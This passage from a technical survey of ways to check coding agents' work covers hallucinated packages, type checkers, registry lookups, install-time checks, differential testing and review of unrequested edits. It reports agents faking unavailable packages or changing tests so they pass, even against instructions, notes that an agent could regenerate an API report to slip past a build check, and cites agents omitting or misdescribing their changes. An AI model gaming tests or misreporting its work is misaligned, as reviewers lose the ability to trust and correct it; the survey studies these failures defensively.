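These are small models from 2023 and 2024, but documentation doesn't reliably solve the problem for stronger models either. In Fan and colleagues' tests, web search halved the rate for GPT-5.2 but didn't help Claude Opus 4.5. Tileria and colleagues found that even naming the right function in the prompt isn't always enough in Android migrations.

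The documentation can be wrong too. The agent skills that told agents to install `react-codeshift`, a package that did not exist, were themselves documentation. Search results may be out of date. In an experiment in *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), an agent looked up Java packages twice in a search index that listed old releases as the newest. Documentation can lower the rate of invented names, but the model's code still needs a separate check.

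### Static analysis

A type checker compares each call with the declared type of the value it uses. In the online shop, it would have reported the call to `sumBy` under the original interface, but the agent had changed the type of `items` to `any`, so the checker had nothing to compare the call with.

Python code often has the same weakness from the start, because the language doesn't require anyone to declare types:

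```python
def tidy(name):               # no declared type
    return name.to_lower()    # no error reported

def tidy_text(name: str):     # declared as text
    return name.to_lower()    # error: text has no to_lower method
```

The real method is `lower`. Without the declaration, `name` could be any object, including one with a `to_lower` method, so a checker has no reason to report an error.

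Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran two Python type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on code that six models had written for three benchmarks that require libraries. Mypy relies mainly on declared types, while Pyright also works out types from the surrounding code. The researchers compared the checkers with their grammar and with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that they asked whether each program would run. The table gives the share of library hallucinations that each method flagged, from the lowest to the highest result across the six models:

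| Method | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright did best overall, flagging between 14% and 85% of the hallucinations. It took about 2.5 seconds per program, compared with one second for Mypy and four for o3-mini.

The percentages overstate how well the tools work. The researchers inspected 200 hallucinations from each benchmark by hand and found that the type checkers had often flagged a program for an unrelated reason. On DS-1000, at least one checker flagged 57% of the sample, but only 38% for the actual problem. On ODEX, the figures were 19% and 4%. False alarms were also common. Only 28% of the GPT-3.5 programs that Pyright flagged on BigCodeBench failed.

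Miranda-Pena and colleagues then estimated that static methods could plausibly catch at most 77% of the inspected hallucinations for DS-1000, 70.5% for ODEX and 48.5% for BigCodeBench. Static tools can't do better because some of the necessary information isn't in the code. For example, a request may mention a "dataset" without saying what kind. The model writes a function for a pandas table, but the test passes it a NumPy array. The function has no declared input type, so a checker can't detect the mismatch before the program runs.

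Unclear inputs or outputs like this caused about a third of the sampled failures on ODEX and BigCodeBench. The ceiling is therefore partly due to vague benchmark tasks, and would probably be higher in a project whose developers declare their types. Some of the other failures depended on data values or came from faults in the tests.

Current tools fall well short of even this limit because of problems that developers could fix. Checkers can lose track of a type as data passes through a program. In pandas, for example, averaging one column of a table can give a different type of result from averaging two. The files that describe a library's functions to the checker also leave some parameter types undefined, so the checker accepts any value for those parameters.

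The study's broad definition of hallucination includes any program that stops with one of four Python errors. One of these, `TypeError`, also occurs when a real function receives the wrong kind of data. Mypy and the grammar did best on missing modules and imports, which only need to be compared with a list of names. Three of the six models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now old, and the other three were small, so the share of bad calls in their code is weak evidence about current models. But a checker will lack the same type information whichever model wrote the program.

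Finding an error also doesn't guarantee a good repair. When the researchers gave o3-mini the checkers' reports, more of the programs ran, but on two of the three benchmarks it did better when it tried to repair the code without the reports.

### Checking symbols against documentation

Hallucination Inspector, the tool that Tileria and colleagues built for Android migrations, avoids some of these problems by checking a language with declared types against a complete specification. It turns the official list of Android's classes, methods and constants into a lookup table, including the methods that each class inherits. It then breaks the model's code into symbols and checks them in two ways:

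1. It looks up each constant and class directly. In the `MediaPlayer` example, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM` isn't in the table, so the tool reports it.
2. It follows each chain of calls from left to right. The chain in the example starts with a `Builder` object, so the tool looks for `setStreamType` among the methods of `Builder`. That method belongs to a different class, and the tool reports it. When a method does exist, the tool looks up what type it returns and checks the next call against that type.

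The tool flagged 73% of the Qwen2.5 migrations that contained an invented symbol and 90% of the Codestral ones, with no false alarms. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, caught only 67% and 56%. Of the migrations GPT-5 mini flagged, a third of those by Qwen2.5 and half of those by Codestral contained no invented symbol.

A Java compiler would also reject these symbols, but it needs a project it can build. Hallucination Inspector works on fragments, so an agent could use it while still writing the code. It misses arguments of the wrong type and invented methods that share a name with a real one but take different parameters. It also handles callbacks poorly, which are functions a program passes to the library to call later. The test covered only 51 migrations, and any other library would need its own lookup table.

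### Registry lookup

A registry lookup checks whether a package exists on PyPI, npm or another registry. A "not found" result is close to conclusive, and Hillah and colleagues give it a 98% probability of meaning that the model hallucinated the name.

Most of the difficulty is in extracting the right names from the code. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a checker around Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the checker flags a package, the model tries again, and after repeated failures a larger Llama model takes over. In an early version, the small model ran out of attempts on 79% of prompts, largely because the checker treated ordinary words such as "github" as packages and did not map `cv2` to `opencv-python`. After Raj and Sahu fixed the extraction and added a list of 24 import names, the small model ran out of attempts on 29% of a larger set of prompts.

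Their results also show that blocking a bad package name doesn't always lead the model to suggest a valid one. Of 300 prompts, many of them written to provoke invented names, 72 still had a flagged package after all retries. The larger model solved only 14 of the 85 cases passed to it, and often failed because it suggested the same names as the smaller one. Raj and Sahu suggest using a backup model from a different family but did not test this.

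A harness can make the lookup automatic. YUL, a hook by Sharma and colleagues, runs before an agent changes the file that lists a project's packages. If a package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and returns a message to choose a real package. It also blocks outdated versions and reports the latest release.

Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 tasks in six package ecosystems but reported results only for outdated versions. Without YUL, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it added the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%. With YUL, they ended on the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs that had started with an outdated one. YUL should work at least as reliably for nonexistent names, since the comparison is simpler, but the experiment didn't test this. YUL also allows install commands without a version number, such as `npm install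 react`, because they fetch the latest release anyway. It therefore doesn't stop such a command from installing an attacker's package.

### When an attacker holds the name

Once an attacker has registered an invented name, a check has to ask whether the package looks trustworthy.

Hillah and colleagues added this kind of check to a registry lookup. Their detector flags packages that are less than 180 days old and have only one release, no named author or almost no description. On 1,734 Python programs, it raised ten flags that the lookup alone did not, all for two packages that the prompts had asked for by name. Hillah and colleagues don't claim that either package is malicious. The detector gives each flag a probability of only about 30%, which is enough to suggest a review but not to block the package.

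The result shows that the check detects new packages, but not that it catches attacks. Neither package was in OSV, the database of known malware. If one had been malicious, a scanner that relied on OSV would have missed it.

Raj and Sahu's detector first looks up the package name on PyPI. If the package exists, a similar second layer uses a classifier (a program trained to sort examples into groups) to examine ten features of the package's name and record. Half of the 179 flags in their tests were for existing packages, which a lookup alone would have accepted.

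Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but they did not inspect each one. Some may be small legitimate projects, and others may be harmless packages with names close to the one the model needed, such as `skimage` instead of `scikit-image`. The figure doesn't mean that attackers hold half of the names that models invent. In Churilov's test, people had registered about 1% of the invented names six months later.

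A rule that flags a package if its record lists no maintainer and no GitHub link did just as well as the classifier. The test sets for the seven models contained only 2 to 12 bad packages each, so small differences between the methods mean little. An attacker can easily defeat the rule by adding a GitHub link, and an honest developer's new package may fail it for months after publication.

Three other precautions protect against different parts of the problem:

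- **A minimum age.** A project can refuse packages or releases that are less than, say, two weeks old. This gives other people time to find malware, but an attacker can wait. It also conflicts with YUL, which insists on the latest release even if it came out an hour ago.
- **Pinned versions.** A project can record the exact version of each package, along with a hash, which is a fingerprint of the file. Later installations then fail if the file has changed. This protects a good choice, but if the first installation was of an attacker's package, pinning preserves the mistake.
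- **Approved lists.** An organisation can allow only packages that somebody has reviewed. An attacker's new package isn't on the list, so registering the name gains nothing. The cost is a review for every new package. PackMonitor can use such a list in place of the full PyPI index, which would remove its main security weakness.

### Installation

Installing a package also looks up its name in the registry, but the package's code may run immediately, so any check of the name has to happen before installation.

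Coding agents don't usually verify packages before installing them. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor on projects whose setup instructions named the wrong package, source or version. None of the four harnesses verified packages automatically. They relied on the model to notice a problem or on a person to approve the command.

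The models corrected obvious misspellings of package names in nearly every run, but they sometimes accepted plausible variants of real names, and they usually installed packages even when the source was untrusted. Results depended on the harness as well as the model. One model caught an untrusted source in all 10 runs in one harness but in 9 of 30 in another. Telling the agent to watch for a particular danger helped only with that danger. Automatically checking names, sources and versions before installation prevented most of the remaining failures.

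These packages existed, so the experiment resembles an attack in which somebody has already registered an invented name. Few studies have measured how often agents install packages whose names they invented themselves. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), the rate of executed installs of invented packages stayed below 3.5% in Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenHands when nobody was trying to manipulate the agent. Agents that can run commands therefore still sometimes try to install invented packages, although most of these attempts would fail with an error.

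Agents also add packages less often than tests of package names might suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 of the agents' pull requests in AIDev and found that only 1.3% added a new dependency. Three-quarters of those specified a version. The count excludes packages that an agent installed while working but did not keep, which can also run harmful code.

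### Running the code

Running a program tests its calls against the installed software, so it can catch problems that static checks miss. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a test of Python projects that agents had set up. Pyright found no missing imports in 90% of the projects, but only 38% passed when the researchers imported the packages.

Even so, a run checks only the lines it reaches, so the shop's two tests missed the call to `sumBy`. Some tools check even less. Repo2Run, an agent system that prepares projects for testing, counts a project as ready once Python can load its test files, without running the tests.

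An agent can also make a missing package appear to work. Matter gave agents small projects that needed a package they couldn't obtain, for example because it was on a private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or changed the tests. SetupX, another system that prepares projects, faked the package or changed the tests in all 16 runs with the model Qwen3.5 Plus, and in 15 of 24 runs when the prompt prohibited doing so.

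The missing packages in these projects were supposed to be real, but an agent gets much the same error when it invents a package name. Suppose an agent working on the online shop imports an invented package for printing invoices, and the installation fails. The agent could then write a local file with the same name that produces a blank PDF. A test that checks only whether a PDF exists would pass, and a type checker would find the import because the local file now supplies it.

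In a simple agent built for the experiment, Matter found it more effective to combine a direct rule against fake packages with a clear way to stop and report the problem. With both in place, neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna faked a package in any of the 16 runs. Gloaguen and colleagues had similarly reduced needless edits by telling agents that they were allowed to make no changes. Matter's remedy was harder to transfer to existing systems. In Repo2Run, it worked only after Matter also gave the agent a dedicated reporting tool and a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing the tests.

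## Which checks catch edits nobody asked for?

No automatic check reliably catches edits nobody asked for. A script can look up a package name on PyPI, but the only record of what the user wanted is usually a short request that leaves most of it out. The available tools detect changes to files, interfaces or results, and somebody then has to compare those changes with the request.

Two of the changes in the online shop's patch show how much each check contributes. The agent rewrote a working loop in `total.ts` and loosened the type of `items` in the shared file `types.ts`.

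| Check | Rewritten loop | Loosened type |
|---|---|---|
| List of changed files | Hidden, because the fix is in the same file | Visible |
| Limit on which files the agent may edit | Allowed | Blocked |
| Interface comparison | Not reported | Reported |
| The shop's two tests | Pass | Pass |
| Running old and new code on the same orders | Same totals | Same totals |
| Human review | Visible, but looks harmless | Visible, if the reviewer reads `types.ts` |

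### Changed files and path limits

The quickest check is to list the files that changed. For the shop, Git's `git diff --stat` command prints this:

```text
 total.ts | 7 +++++--
 types.ts | 2 +-
 2 files changed, 6 insertions(+), 3 deletions(-)
```

The user asked for a fix to `orderTotal`, which is in `total.ts`, so the edit to `types.ts` needs an explanation. The list doesn't show that most of the seven changed lines in `total.ts` are unrelated to the discount.

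A harness can refuse edits outside a list of paths. If the agent may write only to `total.ts`, it can't loosen a type defined in another file, so the type checker reports the invented `sumBy` method. The limit has to cover shell commands as well as the agent's editing tool, because a script can also change files.

Path limits can also block necessary work, such as updating the files that call a function after its parameters change. In the earlier rounding example, a limit to `invoice.ts` would have ruled out the better fix in shared code. A looser rule lets the agent edit shared files but requires a person to approve those edits.

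Even a perfect limit on where an agent may edit would miss most unneeded code. Goel and colleagues checked whether the code blocks in agents' patches were inside functions that developers had changed for the same task. Of the blocks that the tests marked as unneeded, 43% were outside those functions and 57% were inside them, where the agent had good reason to be working.

### Interface comparison

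Some tools compare only the interface definitions in two versions of the code. Each of the three below covers a different kind of interface.

For Python, AexPy extracts the modules, classes, functions and parameters from two versions of a package. It pairs the matching items, lists the differences and grades them by severity. A developer can run it on the code before and after an agent's patch.

*The API report* describes how API Extractor, a tool for TypeScript, writes a summary of a package's public interface to a text file that developers keep in Git. If somebody changes a function's parameters or an exported type without updating the file, the project's automatic build fails. If the shop published `Order` as part of a package, the report would change from `items: Item[]` to `items: any`. The report leaves out function bodies, so the rewritten loop would not appear.

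An agent could get past the failed build without anyone noticing, because building the project locally updates the report automatically and the agent could include the new version in its patch. To make sure someone looks at the change, API Extractor's documentation suggests requiring a project stakeholder to approve any pull request that changes the report.

The third tool covers messages that programs send each other. Many services define these messages in Protobuf, a format that gives each field a number and a type. Buf's *Detecting breaking changes* describes the command `buf breaking`, which compares a Protobuf definition with an earlier version. Suppose the shop sends orders to a warehouse, and an agent changes the `quantity` field from a whole number to text. The shop's code might still work, but the warehouse's software could no longer read the orders. The command would report the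 changed type before the merge.

Buf's rules come in four levels of strictness because a change can break one thing without breaking another. Renaming a field breaks source code generated from the definition, but programs can still read each other's messages. Adding a field is safe for both the code and the messages.

All three tools also report interface changes that the user requested. If the user asks for totals in several currencies, `orderTotal` may need a new parameter, and the developer learns nothing new from a warning about it. Warnings are most informative for tasks that should not change interfaces, such as most bug fixes.

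### Regression tests

Regression tests check whether a change has broken code that used to work. The shop's two tests pass on the agent's patch. Adding a test with a full-price order would expose the call to `sumBy`, but the new loop and the loosened type wouldn't make any test with a valid order fail, because neither changes the total.

Large open-source projects have far more tests, but these also miss many changes in behaviour. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 877 patches, written by three agent systems, that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

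A language model then wrote new tests designed to pass on the developers' patch and fail on the agent's, or the reverse. The new tests exposed a difference in 29.6% of the patches. Running all the developers' tests would have missed more than four-fifths of these.

A difference doesn't have to be a mistake, or even an unrequested change. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand to find out what caused the difference:

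| Cause of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches made the same change in different ways | 36 (46.8%) |
| The agent changed behaviour that the developers left alone | 21 (27.3%) |
| The two patches had no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
| The agent left out a change that the developers made | 4 (5.2%) |

Agents added a change about five times as often as they left one out. In 13 of the 21 patches with an added change, the agent handled extra situations, for example by adding another safety check. In the other eight, it altered the program's logic.

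The researchers judged 22 of the 77 patches certainly wrong and four correct. They could not decide on the other 51, often because a bug report doesn't say what should happen in unusual cases. Three of the 22 wrong patches were wrong because of a change unrelated to the problem. One fixed a bug in Django, a web framework, but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates.

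Another 11 of the wrong patches broke something while fixing the bug. In SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check, whereas the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. That removed the false error, but it also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates. A list of changed files would not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the lines that fixed the bug.

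These patches came from older agent systems, so the rates may be lower today. Later checks by Goel and colleagues suggest the basic problem remains, since most of the code that tests marked as unneeded still changed the program's behaviour.

### Differential testing

Differential testing runs the old and new versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. Nobody has to write down the right answer in advance, which makes it useful where the existing tests are thin. For the shop, three orders would be enough to show its strengths and limits:

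| Order | Old code | Patched code | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items at 60 and 40, 10% discount | 81 | 90 | The requested fix |
| Items at 60 and 40, no discount | 100 | `TypeError` | The invented `sumBy` method |
| No items, 10% discount | 0 | 0 | No difference |

The second row exposes a bug that the shop's tests missed. The first row also differs, but the comparison alone can't show that the user wanted that change. This is the main contrast with Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing experiment, where every difference was a failure because refactoring should never change results.

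Choosing inputs that reach the changed code is difficult in a large project. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, present a tool that does this for Python pull requests:

1. It finds the functions that the pull request changed. If a function is private, meaning that other code isn't supposed to call it directly, the tool traces the calls backwards to a public function that leads to it.
2. It gives a language model the diff and instructions for reaching the changed functions, and asks for tests that will show a difference.
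3. It runs each test on both versions. A difference counts if the outputs differ, if only one version fails, or if the two fail with different types of error.
4. It runs the tests again and discards those with unstable results.
5. It measures which changed lines the tests reached. If some remain, it shows the model the test that came closest and asks for more. It stops when the tests have reached every line or a new round brings no improvement.

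DiffTestGen found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four open-source projects, averaging about 4 cents and 16 minutes per pull request. Knowing how to reach the code mattered more than the number of tests. DiffTestGen found differences in 350 of the 439 pull requests in the larger of two data sets. An earlier tool found them in 277, even though the researchers had it generate more than four times as many tests.

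The three methods compared on that data set all found no difference in 69 pull requests, many of which changed type annotations or restructured code. The shop's loosened type and rewritten loop are changes of this kind. Finding no difference is the desired result for refactoring, but the tests may have missed an input that would reveal one.

To separate intended differences from mistakes, Hu and colleagues had a language model compare each difference with the pull request's description. They applied it to 70 pull requests in which only DiffTestGen had found a difference. The model flagged seven, and the researchers confirmed by hand that five contained real bugs. The developers had already found and fixed two of the five. The researchers did not check the other 63 pull requests by hand, so the number of bugs the model missed is unknown.

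With a coding agent, it matters who wrote the description. If the agent writes "also simplified the handling of undiscounted orders", a model could mistake the shop's faulty shortcut for an intended change. The user's original request would be a better standard, but it is often too short to settle every case.

### Removing unneeded code afterwards

Goel and colleagues tested two automatic ways to clean up a finished patch. In one, they asked each model to justify every block of its own diff and remove any it could not. In the other, software undid one block at a time and left it out if the tests still passed. The software used only the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, which would be available in real work.

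They counted a removed block as needed if the benchmark's tests failed without it or if it added behaviour that the developers' patch shared:

| Result | Model justifies each block | Undo while tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Share of unneeded blocks found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
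| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

The models' own audits did little damage but left about two-thirds of the unneeded code in place. The test-based method found about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, and it broke roughly one patch in nine. The comparison is approximate because the test-based method could run only on patches that had a suitable test command and passed an initial check.

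On the shop's patch, the test-based method would happen to work perfectly, removing the new loop, the loosened type and the shortcut but keeping the fix. If the patch had also included a useful line that rounds totals to whole cents, the method would have removed it, since neither test checks cents. Goel and colleagues found that no available test covered the behaviour of most of the wrongly removed code. Results were worse when the method used only the agent's own tests, with only 86.6% of the patches still working.

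In the audits, the models did show some ability to recognise unrequested changes. Among blocks that the tests marked as unneeded, they removed 40.5% of those that changed behaviour the developers had left alone, but only 14.7% of those whose behaviour matched the developers' patch.

An audit therefore works better if the agent lists the blocks it can't justify and lets the user decide what to remove, instead of removing them automatically. The test-based method is riskier to run unattended, but it could produce a similar list for a reviewer. Both methods work on a finished patch, whereas asking the agent to preserve existing code can prevent some of the extra edits.

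### What maintainers reject

A human reviewer can compare a patch with the request, the project's habits and its unwritten plans. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

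Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate allows for considerable disagreement between reviewers. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the models' benchmark scores.

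The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for most rejections:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't solve the problem, or the solution has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch touches unrelated code and causes a failure there.
- **Code quality:** the code is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

The second reason describes a harmful unrequested edit, and the third can include a harmless one, such as needless extra code. But a patch can have poor style without any unrequested edits, and a failed fix may contain nothing extra, so the result doesn't measure how often agents make unrequested edits. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models, which is consistent with the poor results of OpenAI's models in the over-editing experiments on single functions.

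METR made the review more lenient by deleting leftover debugging files beforehand and telling the maintainers not to demand tests. But the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and newer models may do better.

### Changes that nobody reviews

Many pull requests from coding agents may never get the human review that could catch an unrequested edit. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues that found no recorded human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Someone may still have read some of them, since a developer who runs an agent can inspect the diff in the editor before opening the pull request, and GitHub would have no record of it.

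Many pull requests by AI agents seem to get little attention before they are merged. In *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) examined 19,881 merged pull requests by agents in the AIDev collection. More than half were merged within five minutes, and the researchers describe the merging as largely automated.

Projects that can't review every change need a rule for choosing which ones to review. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn suggest requiring human review based on size, such as when a pull request changes more than five files. Ogenrwot and Businge propose using the number of files and commits as early signs of a wide-ranging change. Such rules would flag an agent's rewrite of half a project but miss the shop's patch, which changes only two files. A rule that also required review of changes to shared interfaces would have flagged the patch.

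Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier, merged one, using a language model to classify the candidates. When the model classified a pull request as such a fix, a human reviewer agreed in 90% of the cases checked. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' merged pull requests had received a confirmed fix.

The study compared agents' and humans' pull requests from the same period, with the same popularity threshold of 500 GitHub stars. Fixes were needed for 3.7% of the agents' pull requests and 2.3% of the humans'. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes came within the first week.

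The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the fixes, and people opened 27.4%. Someone may still have had to notice the problem and ask the agent to fix it.

These figures are a rough guide to how many faults get past review. They include bugs in the requested code but leave out harmless extra code and any faults that nobody noticed within a month. The difference between agents and people may partly reflect the kinds of task each took on.

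Another sign of unneeded work is code that is soon removed. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that later commits removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.1% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was three days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. Some of the removed code may have been unnecessary from the start, but Pham and Ghaleb point instead to agents doing more work on tests and documentation, where code changes quickly.

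### Do agents describe their changes accurately?

A reviewer with little time may read only a pull request's description. On average, agents' descriptions match their changes about as well as people's do. Ogenrwot and Businge used language models to turn each description and diff into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how similar the two were. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 for agents and 0.78 for people with another.

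Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' messages for single commits matched the code better than people's did, with median scores of 0.72 for agents and 0.68 for people. But when a pull request contained several commits, agents' descriptions of the whole request matched the commit messages slightly less well than people's did, at 0.86 compared with 0.88. This second check compares the description only with the commit messages, so it would not detect a change that both left out.

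Similarity scores are poorly suited to finding omissions. The shop agent's summary, "Fixed the double discount in `orderTotal`; all tests pass", would probably score well because it has much in common with the diff, but it doesn't mention the loosened type that could break other files. To find these omissions, researchers would have to list the changes in each patch and check whether the description covers every one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite work by Gong and colleagues showing that agents occasionally misdescribe their own changes.

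Until agents describe their changes more reliably, the list of changed files is a useful check on their summaries. If a summary doesn't explain why a listed file changed, the reviewer can start with that file.

### Mergeability benchmarks

Benchmark makers have begun to score patches on more than whether they pass tests. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) announced a benchmark that assesses whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version combined hidden tests with a grading guide written by maintainers. The guide covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean builds and style, and the project's own conventions.

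This approach can penalise some edits that ordinary tests miss. A maintainer who knows the shop's files share `Order` could include a rule against loosening it. But the maintainer has to foresee the problem or write a rule broad enough to cover it, and an agent can always make an unneeded change that nobody expected.

A mergeability score also doesn't show how common unrequested edits are, because it combines them with every other reason for rejecting a patch, including fixes that don't work.
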